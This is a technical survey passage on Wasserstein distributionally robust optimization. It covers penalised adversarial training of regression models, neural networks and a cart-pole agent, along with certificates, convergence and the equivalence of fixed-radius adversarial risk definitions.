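With a budget chosen in this way, the lowest worst-case loss differs from the lowest achievable expected loss by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$. For a 95% confidence level, this holds with probability at least 90% in large samples. The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the test data may come from a different population, the budget has to reflect how much the populations could differ, which cannot be determined from the training sample.

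The bound also doesn't depend on the noise level, a property statisticians call pivotal. In the ordinary lasso, the penalty coefficient must grow with the noise, because noisier outputs create larger chance correlations with the features that the penalty must suppress. In the square-root lasso, $\sqrt M$ also grows with the noise, which cancels the effect of the larger correlations.

Stefansson and colleagues show that every order from 2 to infinity has this property. Their error bounds require

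$$\delta > 2 \cdot \frac{\left\lVert \frac1n \sum_i \epsilon_i x_i \right\rVert}{\left(\frac1n \sum_i |\epsilon_i|^q\right)^{1/q}},$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in the $i$-th output. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The right-hand side is twice the threshold for zero weights, with the noise in place of the outputs, so $\delta$ must be more than twice what would make a model trained on pure noise ignore its inputs. For normal noise and bounded features, a $\delta$ proportional to $\sqrt{\log(d)/n}$ is enough with high probability.

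A fixed penalty coefficient is not pivotal, because the coefficient that matches a budget $\rho$ is $\gamma = \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2 + \lVert \beta \rVert_*\sqrt{M/\rho}$, which depends on the residuals through $M$. Recording the outputs in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies the matching coefficient by 100 but leaves the budget unchanged.

### How well the theory predicts the errors

Stefansson and colleagues measure error as the mean squared difference between the trained model's predictions and the true model's predictions on the training inputs. With $\delta$ chosen as above, their bound on this error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for every order. The bound shrinks as $1/n$ if the adversary uses the max norm, the number of nonzero true weights is fixed, and the features satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which rules out certain combinations of features that nearly cancel.

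They tested both rates in simulations, using only synthetic data and orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞. With ten independent features, five of which affected the output, the error fell as $1/n$. To produce the slower rate, they used two features whose correlation rose with the sample size, from 0.95 at 4,096 data points to 0.97 at 10,240. The error then fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, but this is a weak test of the rate because the largest sample was only 2.5 times the smallest. The bounds depend little on the order, though the authors leave open whether the choice of order would matter for some datasets.

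People often choose the regularisation coefficient by cross-validation, which tries many values and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. Blanchet and colleagues compared this with their formula, which requires only one training run. In their simulation, three of 300 correlated features affected the output and the noise had variance 100, so no model could have an expected squared error below 100. The table gives test errors averaged over 100 repetitions.

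| Training points | Budget from theory | Cross-validation | Ordinary least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 122.6 | 117.3 | 702.7 |
| 700 | 118.0 | 115.5 | 178.4 |
| 3,500 | 108.4 | 113.8 | 114.8 |
| 10,000 | 106.0 | 112.8 | 107.7 |

Cross-validation did better on the two smaller samples and the theoretical budget on the two larger ones. The result at 10,000 points is odd, because cross-validation did worse than least squares even though a coefficient near zero would have nearly reproduced the least-squares fit. Perhaps the candidate values did not go low enough. The pattern was similar with 600 features, but several reported test errors fell below 100, so those figures should be read with caution.

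The worst-case loss exceeded 100 in 96% to 98% of runs, slightly more often than the intended 95%. On a real diabetes dataset with 64 features and 142 training points, the theoretical budget gave a test error of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 for least squares.

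## Neural networks with squared-distance cost and fixed labels

For the regression models above, the adversary's best perturbation has a formula or an easy limit. A neural network has neither, so training one against the adversary requires a numerical search for the worst perturbation of each input. Sinha and colleagues brought the penalised surrogate to deep learning by working out when that search is easy. Instead of training for a prescribed budget, they fix $\gamma$ at a value large enough for gradient ascent to find the supremum, then calculate the cost of the resulting perturbations. Their cost function is the squared Euclidean distance between inputs, with an infinite cost for changing a label so that labels stay fixed.

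### A penalty steep enough to leave one peak

At a data point $(x_0, y_0)$ the adversary maximises

$$f(x) = \ell(\theta; (x, y_0)) - \gamma \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2.$$

If the loss is smooth in $x$ with constant $L$, it can rise above its tangent plane at $x$ by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert x' - x \rVert^2$. The squared distance rises above its own tangent plane by exactly $\lVert x' - x \rVert^2$. Combining the two gives

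$$f(x') \le f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot (x' - x) - \left(\gamma - \tfrac{L}{2}\right)\lVert x' - x \rVert^2.$$

When $\gamma > L/2$, the threshold given earlier, the last term is negative for every $x' \neq x$. Where the gradient of $f$ is zero, the middle term is also zero, so every other point has a lower value. The objective therefore has a single peak, which is the only point where gradient ascent can stop. Sinha and colleagues state the threshold as $\gamma \ge L$ because they allow any cost that curves at least as much as half the squared distance. The full squared distance curves twice as much, which halves the threshold.

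Gradient ascent with step size $1/(2\gamma)$ takes a simple form here:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x_0 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\nabla_x \ell(\theta; (x, y_0)).$$

Each such step shrinks the distance between any two inputs by a factor of at least $2\gamma/L$, so above the threshold the steps converge geometrically to the maximiser. In the earlier logistic example, with $L = 6.25$ and $\gamma = 4.57$, each step leaves at most 68% of the previous error, and 15 steps leave less than 0.4% of the initial error.

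The first step from $x_0$ gives the earlier small-perturbation estimate, which uses the gradient at the original input. The maximiser instead satisfies $T_\gamma = x_0 + \nabla_x \ell(T_\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that this is a backward Euler step, a standard way to follow a gradient by evaluating it at the end of each step rather than the start.

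This equation also shows that the guarantee covers only a small amount of robustness. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $K$ in the input, the adversary moves no input further than $K/(2\gamma)$, which is less than $K/L$ when $\gamma$ is above the threshold. For the logistic classifier, $K/L = 5/6.25 = 0.8$. Training against longer moves requires a $\gamma$ below the threshold, so Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

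### ReLU networks have no threshold

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0, u)$. The slope of this function jumps from 0 to 1 at $u = 0$, so no constant $L$ exists and no $\gamma$ is large enough.

Gradient ascent can miss the supremum of the penalised objective even when the loss is $\max(0, x)$ in one dimension. With the data point at $x_0 = -0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$, the objective is 0 at $x_0$ and reaches its supremum, $0.04 - 10 \cdot 0.05^2 = 0.015$, at $x = 0.04$. But the loss is flat at $x_0$, so gradient ascent starting there never moves. The same happens for every data point between $-1/(4\gamma)$ and 0, an interval that shrinks as $\gamma$ grows but never disappears.

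Sinha and colleagues also show that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof builds on a result of Katz and colleagues, who encoded logic puzzles in ReLU networks. The proof covers an adversary who may change each input feature within fixed limits. The paper also cites it for the penalised supremum, but that would need a further argument. Hardness in either form concerns the worst networks that one could build, so the search may or may not be hard for networks that people actually train.

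The paper's remedy is to replace ReLUs with exponential linear units (ELUs), which compute $u$ for positive $u$ and $e^u - 1$ for negative $u$. The two pieces meet with the same slope, so a network of ELUs is smooth and has a finite threshold, which $\gamma$ still has to exceed. Some searches remain hard, because smooth networks can approximate ReLU networks arbitrarily closely if $L$ is allowed to grow.

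### One step of training

The algorithm repeats three operations.

1. Draw a data point $(x_0, y_0)$ from the training sample.
2. Starting at $x_0$, run gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty to obtain a perturbed input $\hat x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters at $(\hat x, y_0)$ and take a step downhill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; (\hat x, y_0))$. If the parameters must stay within some set, project them back onto it.

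The experiments used 15 ascent steps, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, a slowdown similar to that of other forms of adversarial training.

The third operation treats $\hat x$ as a fixed input, even though the best perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. An envelope argument, also known as Danskin's theorem, justifies this. Let $x^*(\theta)$ be the maximiser. By the chain rule, the gradient of the surrogate is

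$$\nabla_\theta \phi_\gamma = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; (x^*, y_0)) + \left(\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x f(x^*).$$

The second term is zero because $x^*$ maximises $f$. A small shift of the maximiser changes the adversary's objective only to second order, so the gradient at the perturbed input is the exact gradient of the surrogate. The penalty term does not depend on $\theta$ at a fixed $\hat x$, so its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also zero.

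In the logistic example, the original input has margin 1 and the adversary at $\gamma = 4.57$ lowers it to $-1$. Scaling all the weights up by 1% lowers the loss at the original input by about 0.0027, so ordinary training enlarges the weights. The same scaling raises the loss at the perturbed input by about 0.0073 and the surrogate by the same amount, so robust training shrinks the weights.

The argument needs a unique maximiser. If two perturbations tie, the surrogate has a kink in $\theta$ and the gradient depends on which of the two the search happens to find. Strong concavity rules out ties and also limits how fast the maximiser moves. Let $L_{x\theta}$ bound how fast the loss's input gradient changes with the parameters. Sinha and colleagues show that

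$$\lVert x^*(\theta_1) - x^*(\theta_2) \rVert \le \frac{L_{x\theta}}{2\gamma - L}\, \lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert,$$

with the constants adapted here to squared distance. Near the threshold the denominator approaches zero, so a tiny parameter step can send the worst-case input a long way.

### How fast training converges

Let $F(\theta)$ be the average surrogate over the distribution from which training draws its data points. With a suitable constant step size, the gradients at the first $T$ steps satisfy

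$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla F(\theta^t) \rVert^2 \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{\frac{8 L_\phi \Delta}{T}} + \frac{2 L_{\theta x}^2}{2\gamma - L}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ bounds how far $F$ can fall from its starting value, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient from a single data point, and $L_{\theta x}$ bounds how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input. The constant $L_\phi = L_{\theta\theta} + L_{\theta x}L_{x\theta}/(2\gamma - L)$ measures the smoothness of the surrogate in $\theta$, and $L_{\theta\theta}$ measures that of the training loss. The inner search falls short of the supremum by at most $\epsilon$.

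The first term is the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex function. A hundred times as many steps reduce it by a factor of ten. The second term doesn't shrink with more training, because an inner search that always stops before reaching the maximum gives a biased gradient at every step. Since ascent converges geometrically above the threshold, a few more inner steps make $\epsilon$ much smaller. Both terms grow without limit as $\gamma$ falls towards $L/2$.

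A small gradient means that training has nearly stopped improving, possibly at a poor solution. The result is stronger when the loss is convex in the parameters, because training then approaches the best solution at the rate $1/\sqrt T$.

The theorem also assumes a single $L$ for all parameters in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and even logistic regression violates this. Its $L$ is $\lVert w \rVert^2/4$, so at $\gamma = 4.57$ the search loses its guarantee once $\lVert w \rVert$ exceeds $\sqrt{8\gamma} \approx 6.05$. The algorithm's projection step can limit the weights, which would satisfy the assumption, but for a deep network it is hard to say what the limit should be. Sinha and colleagues instead suggest an approximate check on the trained network, computing the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at each training point to see whether the penalty outweighs the loss's upward curvature. The search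 starts at the training point, so this check does not test the curvature along the rest of its path.

### A certificate for new data

Training on a sample leaves open how the model does when an adversary perturbs new data. Let $P_0$ be the distribution that generated the sample, and suppose the loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

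$$\sup_{P:\, W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) + \epsilon_n(t)$$

for all $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once. The first two terms on the right are the dual bound from the budget formula, evaluated on the training sample. The third is a statistical error that pays for using the sample in place of $P_0$.

The first two terms form the straight line of slope $\gamma$ from the earlier proof. At the achieved budget, this line touches the concave curve of worst-case losses on the sample, so the certificate is tightest there. The two logistic data points show how much looser the certificate is at other budgets when $\gamma$ stays at 4.57.

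| Budget $\rho$ | Exact worst-case loss on the sample | Certificate without statistical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.181 | 0.317 |
| 0.080 (achieved) | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 0.16 | 1.015 | 1.048 |

Since the bound holds for every $\gamma$ simultaneously, one can choose a different $\gamma$ for each budget. At $\rho = 0.16$, a value of about 3.8 closes the gap. But large budgets require values below $L/2$, where the surrogate is hard to compute. Beyond the budget that matches $\gamma = L/2$, the best certificate with a guaranteed search rises linearly with slope $L/2$, while the true curve falls increasingly below that line.

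The certificate is valid only if the inner search finds the true supremum. If the ascent stops at a lower local maximum, the computed surrogate is too small and may not give an upper bound, so the guarantee can be false. The same failure during training only weakens the adversary.

### What the statistical error costs

The error $\epsilon_n(t)$ depends on the covering number of the model class. This is the smallest number of reference functions such that every loss function $\ell(\theta; \cdot)$ in the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them at all data points. A richer class needs more reference functions and has a larger error, because some model in it is more likely to fit the sample by chance. If the model has $d$ parameters in a set of finite diameter and the loss is Lipschitz in those parameters, the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

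The bound's dependence on $n$ is no worse than in ordinary learning theory, even though the adversary chooses among infinitely many distributions. The bound is of little use for deep networks, however, because they often have more parameters than training points. The error can then exceed $M$, an upper bound on the loss. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and their plots of the certificate omit the statistical error.

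Held-out data give a much tighter bound, because only one model is under test and the bound needs no covering number. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and one fixes both the trained model and $\gamma$ before looking at the test set. The surrogates at the test points are then independent values in the same range, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, applies to them. With 10,000 test points, the average surrogate under $P_0$ exceeds the test average by at most $0.012M$ with 95% confidence. The search must still find the supremum at every test point.

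Sinha and colleagues show that the achieved budget also generalises. The average cost of the adversary's moves on the training sample is close to the average cost on $P_0$, again with an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. So when $n$ is large compared with $d$, a network that appears stable on its training data cannot be much less stable on new data.

In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) see the need to know the smoothness constant $L$ as the main obstacle. They argue that one can compute Sinha and colleagues' certificate only for small networks, because for larger ones the available bounds on $L$ are intractable or so loose that the certificate becomes vacuous. Their own certificate needs only a bounded loss and scales to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. However, it measures change by the Hellinger distance, which compares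 how much probability two distributions assign to the same data points, so it suits shifts in how common different kinds of data are. Two distributions with no data points in common have the maximum distance of 1, however close their points lie, so their certificate cannot replace one designed for small perturbations of images.

### Later guarantees without smoothness

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, remove the added error term by building it into the budget. With high probability, and for every model in the class at once, the worst-case loss on the sample is at least as large as the expected loss on $P_0$, as long as

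$$\rho > \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{and} \quad n > \frac{16(\alpha + \beta)^2}{\rho_{\text{crit}}^2}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the model class and the confidence level. The critical radius $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest average cost, over all models in the class, of moving the data to points where a model's loss is highest. Once the budget reaches $\rho_{\text{crit}}$, some model's worst-case loss equals its maximum loss, and the bound becomes vacuous.

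Their proof needs no smoothness, so it covers ReLU networks. It also avoids the rate $n^{-1/d}$ that follows from asking the budget to reach the true distribution. But $\alpha$ still grows with the richness of the class, roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. For squared distance, a budget of order $1/\sqrt n$ corresponds to moves of length $n^{-1/4}$. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $K$ in the data, the worst-case loss on the sample overestimates the expected loss by at most

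$$K\sqrt{\rho + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}}$$

for budgets well below the critical radius. At the smallest permitted budget, halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data.

The theorem requires a continuous cost with finite values, so it applies when changing a label has a finite cost but not when labels are fixed. It compares the robust loss only with the expected loss on unperturbed new data, whereas Sinha and colleagues' certificate also covers perturbed data.

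Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, address both points. They allow an infinite transport cost for changing labels and keep the budget fixed as the sample grows, which is the natural setting when the threat is an attacker and not sampling error. They compare the lowest worst-case loss that any model achieves on the sample with the lowest that any model could achieve on $P_0$. If the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$, where $\beta$ now denotes this upper limit, the probability that the sample value exceeds the $P_0$ value by $2D_n + \eta$ or more is at most $e^{-2\eta^2 n/\beta^2}$, and the same bound holds for the reverse difference. $D_n$ measures the complexity of the model class and goes to zero under suitable conditions. With 10,000 data points and $\eta = 0.02\beta$, this bound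 is about 0.0003.

These results assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the input, but place no condition on its curvature. They also apply to costs that penalise only the distance an input moves beyond a set threshold. For plain squared distance, one of the lemmas implies that the surrogate exceeds the training loss by at most $K^2/(4\gamma)$. This bound has the same form as the small-perturbation estimate $\lVert g_i \rVert^2/(4\gamma)$, with the largest possible gradient in place of the actual one, but it holds at every $\gamma$. The lemma helps control the budget formula, in which $\gamma$ ranges over an unbounded interval.

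Neither of these later papers makes the supremum easier to compute. Their statistical results hold for exact worst-case losses, and there is still no general way to compute them for a ReLU network.

### Rings and handwritten digits

The first experiment by Sinha and colleagues used points in the plane, labelled by whether they lie inside or outside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. They removed points near the circle, which left an empty ring between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points were inside the circle. They then trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units, using $\gamma = 2$. With ELUs, this value of $\gamma$ made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data.

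Since most points lie inside, a robust boundary should sit towards the outer edge of the gap. Ordinary training and training with the fast gradient method both produced lopsided boundaries. Penalised training pushed the boundary further out, and it was nearly circular with ELUs but still uneven with ReLUs. This matches the theory's prediction, though the evidence consists of pictures of a toy problem.

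The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and a convolutional network with ELUs. The penalty weight $\gamma$ was 0.04 times the mean Euclidean norm of the images, which is 9.21, so $\gamma \approx 0.37$. At this value the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training points. The guarantee does not cover the other 2%, so the plotted certificate would, strictly speaking, be an estimate even if it included the missing statistical error.

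The comparison included ordinary training and three methods with a fixed radius: the fast gradient method, an iterated version of it, and projected-gradient training. All of them kept at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Under 15-step projected-gradient attacks, in both the Euclidean and the max norm, every robust method made fewer errors than ordinary training, and penalised training made the fewest.

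To make the comparison fair, Sinha and colleagues set the squared radius of the competing methods equal to the achieved budget of the penalised model. The match is not quite even, because the budget adversary is stronger than the radius adversary. This may explain some of the advantage of penalised training, and a slightly larger radius might have narrowed the gap.

They also measured how far a penalised adversary moves the test images for each trained model, and the average squared distance differed by orders of magnitude between training methods. It was smallest for penalised training, and they attribute this to smaller gradients near the data. The test favours the penalised model, though, because that model was trained against the same adversary.

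### Larger budgets and the max norm

Halving $\gamma$ to about 0.18 gave the training adversary a larger budget. The inner problem then failed to be strongly concave for more than 10% of the training points, and the methods differed less clearly. Sinha and colleagues say that their method becomes a heuristic like the others in this range. When they trained models with smaller and smaller penalties and attacked each with the same adversary, the gains in robustness also diminished.

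The weakest results came from comparisons with models trained against max-norm attacks. Those models used a radius equal to the average largest pixel change that the penalised adversary made. At small budgets, all methods did about equally well. At large budgets, penalised training did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against strong attacks, especially max-norm ones.

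This is unsurprising given the geometry. Changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.1 is a small move in the max norm but has Euclidean length 2.8, nearly a third of the mean length of an image. An adversary penalised for squared Euclidean distance concentrates on the most influential pixels and rarely makes such a move, so the model gets little training against it.

Using the squared max norm as the transport cost brings the training adversary closer to the attack but loses strong concavity. If the first pixel has changed by 0.4, the second can change by up to 0.4 without increasing the transport cost, so the penalty adds no curvature in that direction, whatever $\gamma$ is. Plain gradient ascent also works badly, because the penalty acts only on the pixels with the largest change. Sinha and colleagues instead take an ascent step on the loss alone and then cap every pixel change at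 a common level, which they find by sorting the changes. This heuristic produced the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as before.

### Balancing a pole

The last experiment moved from classification to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An episode ends after 400 steps, or earlier if the pole tips too far or the cart strays too far. The agent learns a table of each action's long-run value for each combination of 30 angles and 15 angular speeds. In robust training, a penalised adversary shifts each new state towards a lower reward before the agent updates its table.

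The tests changed the pole's mass or length by a factor of two, or gravity by a factor of five. The table gives episode lengths averaged over 1,000 trials, with standard errors of at most 4.8 steps.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Lighter pole, longer pole or weaker gravity | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
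| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are the paper's clearest gains, and they occur under changes in physics that the training adversary never made directly. The paper compares no other robust method here, because the authors saw no well-defined radius to give one. The theory also does not strictly apply, because the reward, $e^{-|a|}$ for a pole at angle $a$, has a sharp peak when the pole is upright. For an adversary trying to lower the reward, this peak is the same kind of kink as in a ReLU. The kink does little harm because the reward depends only on the angle, which makes the search one-dimensional.

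### Outside scrutiny

Soon after the paper appeared, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined the defences accepted at the same conference. Of nine defences without certificates, seven appeared robust because their gradients misled an attacker's search. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. This test, the best known of that period, excluded Sinha and colleagues' method because it came with provable claims.

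The omission is reasonable for the range that the proofs cover, but it leaves larger budgets untested, where the method has no proof. Sinha and colleagues' attacks took 15 steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, as many as each attack needed to converge. The difference could matter for a defence that works by shrinking gradients. Small gradients may mean that the loss is flat around the data, or that it is flat only at the starting point and a short attack makes too little progress to reach steeper areas. Longer attacks from several starting points would help distinguish these cases.

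Later work has mostly tried to improve the inner search. In *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu and Zhu (2025) add random noise to each ascent step, so that the search samples perturbed inputs, favouring those with a high loss after the penalty. Without the noise, their method reduces to Sinha and colleagues' ascent. The noise can move the search between peaks, which would help most when $\gamma$ is below the threshold. It also changes the problem, because the adversary spreads each data point over many destinations instead of choosing the best one. Another variant removes candidates with low values and duplicates those with high values, which is meant to help the search escape local peaks.

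*Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* replaces the separate searches with one neural network that learns to map every input to its perturbed version, and reports better results. The penalised equality implies that no map can give the adversary a higher value than the separate suprema do. So if a learned map finds more harmful perturbations at the same $\gamma$, gradient ascent must have stopped short of the supremum at some data points.

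## Adversarial training within a fixed radius

Sinha and colleagues compared their penalised networks with projected-gradient adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2017. That method trains against an adversary that can move each input by up to the same radius $\varepsilon$ without penalty, but cannot change its label.

The search for each worst-case input starts somewhere within the radius, often at a random point, and repeats two operations. It takes a gradient step that raises the loss, then projects the result back to the nearest point within the radius. In the max norm, one round is

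$$x \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; (x, y_0))),\; x_0 - \varepsilon,\; x_0 + \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the clip function returns any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ to the limit. A single round from $x_0$ with $\eta = \varepsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method. After the last round, training takes a parameter step at the perturbed input, as the penalised algorithm does. No penalty bends the objective downwards here, so the search can stop at a local maximum.

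### A cost of zero or infinity

Fixed-radius training is nevertheless a penalised problem, with the cost

$$c((x, y), (x_0, y_0)) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon \text{ and } y = y_0, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At any $\gamma > 0$, a forbidden destination has value $-\infty$ in the surrogate and a permitted one has its full loss, so

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; (x_0, y_0)) = \sup_{x:\, d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; (x, y_0)).$$

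The surrogate no longer depends on $\gamma$. For the two logistic data points with margins 1 and 3, a radius of 0.4 gives surrogates of 1.313 and 0.313, whether $\gamma$ is 0.01 or 1,000. Only $\varepsilon$, which is now part of the cost function, controls the adversary's strength.

The budget also has no effect. The average cost of a transport plan is zero if it keeps almost all mass within the radius, and infinite otherwise. Every budget, including zero, therefore allows the same distributions, and $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$ is constant. The achieved budget is zero however far the adversary moves the inputs within the radius, so we have to measure the squared lengths of its moves separately to compare it with an adversary whose transport cost is squared distance.

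Adversarial training within a fixed radius corresponds to a transport cost that is zero between points within that radius of each other and infinite otherwise. The duality theorems for norms and powers of a metric don't cover this cost, because they require a positive cost between different points. The theorem of Sinha and colleagues allows zero cost between different points but not infinite costs. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows both, so it covers fixed-radius training on any Polish space.

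Because moves within the radius have zero cost, the transport cost between distributions is no longer a distance. At a radius of 0.4, moving a point from 0 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.8 has zero cost, but moving it from 0 to 0.8 has infinite cost, which violates the triangle inequality. The duality proof never uses that inequality, so it still holds.

There is also a way to keep every move except staying put at a positive cost. Charge the distance $d(x, x_0)$ within the radius and infinity beyond it, and set the budget to $\rho = \varepsilon$. No plan of finite cost moves anything further than $\varepsilon$, so the average cost never exceeds the budget. The dual formula agrees, because for each data point

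$$\gamma\varepsilon + \sup_{d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon} \{\ell(\theta; (x, y_0)) - \gamma\, d(x, x_0)\} = \sup_{d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon} \{\ell(\theta; (x, y_0)) + \gamma(\varepsilon - d(x, x_0))\}.$$

The added term is never negative, so the minimum is at $\gamma = 0$, provided we treat zero times infinity as infinity. With this cost, a positive $\gamma$ does matter, because it discourages long moves even within the radius.

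### A limit on the longest move

The same adversary has a description in terms of distributions. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits Staib and Jegelka, in 2017, with treating pointwise adversarial training as a special case of Wasserstein robust optimisation. The relevant distance is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which depends only on the longest move. Applied to the inputs of one class at a time, the statement is

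$$\sup_{P:\, W_\infty(P, \hat P) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] = \mathbb{E}_{Z_0 \sim \hat P}\Big[\sup_{z:\, d(z, z_0) \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; z)\Big]_{z_0 = Z_0}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove this result on a Polish space for any finite, continuous cost function in place of $d$. A cost that is infinite when the label changes meets neither condition, so the theorem must be applied to each class separately.

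One can also charge the adversary $\lambda$ per unit of the longest move. The value is then

$$\sup_{r \ge 0} \left\{ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{z:\, d(z, z_i) \le r} \ell(\theta; z) - \lambda r \right\}.$$

The supremum over $r$ stands outside the average, so the data points share one radius and the problem does not split into one problem per point. A penalty of $\lambda$ per unit on the longest move also cannot always produce a given radius. For the logistic classifier with $\lVert w \rVert = 5$, the average worst-case loss is convex in $r$, with a slope that approaches 5 as $r$ grows. The adversary does not move if $\lambda \geq 5$ and has no best move if $\lambda < 5$, so no $\lambda$ gives a radius of 0.4. With the zero-or-infinity cost, by contrast, the problem is separable but $\lambda$ has no effect.

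### One on one side, zero on the other

Without continuity, the ∞-Wasserstein statement can fail completely. Zhang and colleagues spread the nominal distribution evenly along the left edge of the unit square and set the loss to 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. Moving from $(x_1, x_2)$ to a different point $(y_1, y_2)$ costs

$$\begin{cases} 101 + |x_1 - y_1| & \text{if } x_2 = y_2, \\ 100 + |x_1 - y_1| + |x_2 - y_2| & \text{if } x_2 \ne y_2. \end{cases}$$

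Moving a point across the square has a cost of 102 if its height stays the same, and 101 plus the size of the change if its height changes. Every route to the right edge therefore has a cost above 101, so an adversary limited to a cost of 101 per point cannot reach that edge and causes a loss of 0.

We can move the mass to an even distribution along the right edge by cutting the left edge into an even number of strips of height $h$ and swapping neighbouring strips in pairs as the mass crosses. Each point changes height by exactly $h$, so every move costs $101 + h$. Since $h$ can be arbitrarily small, the infimum over plans of the largest cost is exactly 101. This distribution therefore satisfies the limit, and its loss is 1.

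The mismatch arises because no plan attains the infimum. If both sides use a strict inequality, Zhang and colleagues need only the interchangeability principle, because when the infimum is strictly below the limit, some plan is also below it. The mismatch doesn't occur in Euclidean space with the usual distance, where some plan always attains the ∞-Wasserstein distance, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes.

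The zero-or-infinity formulation also works in this example. It assigns cost 0 to every move whose original cost is at most 101 and infinite cost to every other move. No plan from the left edge to the right edge then has a finite average cost, so the problematic distribution is excluded and both sides equal 0.

Strict and non-strict limits on the perturbation distance can give different worst-case losses even when a valid duality holds for each. Suppose there is one data point, and the loss is 0 at distances below 1 from it and 1 at distances of 1 or more. The worst-case loss is 1 if the adversary can move the point by a distance of exactly 1, but 0 if the distance must be less than 1. If the limit applies to the average perturbation instead, the strict and non-strict versions give the same worst-case loss for any positive budget, because that loss is a concave function of the budget and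 therefore continuous there.

### When definitions of adversarial risk agree

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares four definitions of the risk under general losses from an adversary with a fixed radius.

| Definition | What the adversary chooses |
|---|---|
| Expected supremum | the worst point within $\varepsilon$ of each input |
| Transport map | one destination for each input, through a measurable function |
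| Markov kernel | a random destination for each input |
| ∞-Wasserstein | a new input distribution for each class, within distance $\varepsilon$ of the old one |

A map is a special case of a kernel, and a kernel produces a distribution within the ∞-Wasserstein limit, so the last three risks never decrease from one row to the next. The expected supremum equals the ∞-Wasserstein risk on a Polish space if the loss is upper semi-analytic in the input, as every Borel function is. In Euclidean space, Lebesgue measurability is enough. All four risks are equal if the loss is upper semi-continuous, because a measurable map can then send every input to a maximiser. This holds for a continuous network with cross-entropy loss.

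For the error rate of a two-class classifier, which jumps at the decision boundary, the expected supremum, transport-map and ∞-Wasserstein definitions agree for any Borel decision region. Some papers use a shortcut that counts an input as vulnerable if its distance to the wrong region is at most $\varepsilon$, which does not always agree with these definitions. Suppose the wrong region is the interval $(0, 1]$ and the input lies at $-\varepsilon$. Its distance to the region is $\varepsilon$, but every point of the region is further away, so no permitted move causes an error. If the inputs in each class have a density, such borderline inputs have probability zero and the shortcut is exact.

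The measurability problem noted earlier for the surrogate also arises here. Pydi and Jog show that for every positive radius there is a Borel set whose expansion by that radius is not Borel. They fix this by assigning probabilities to a larger collection of sets.

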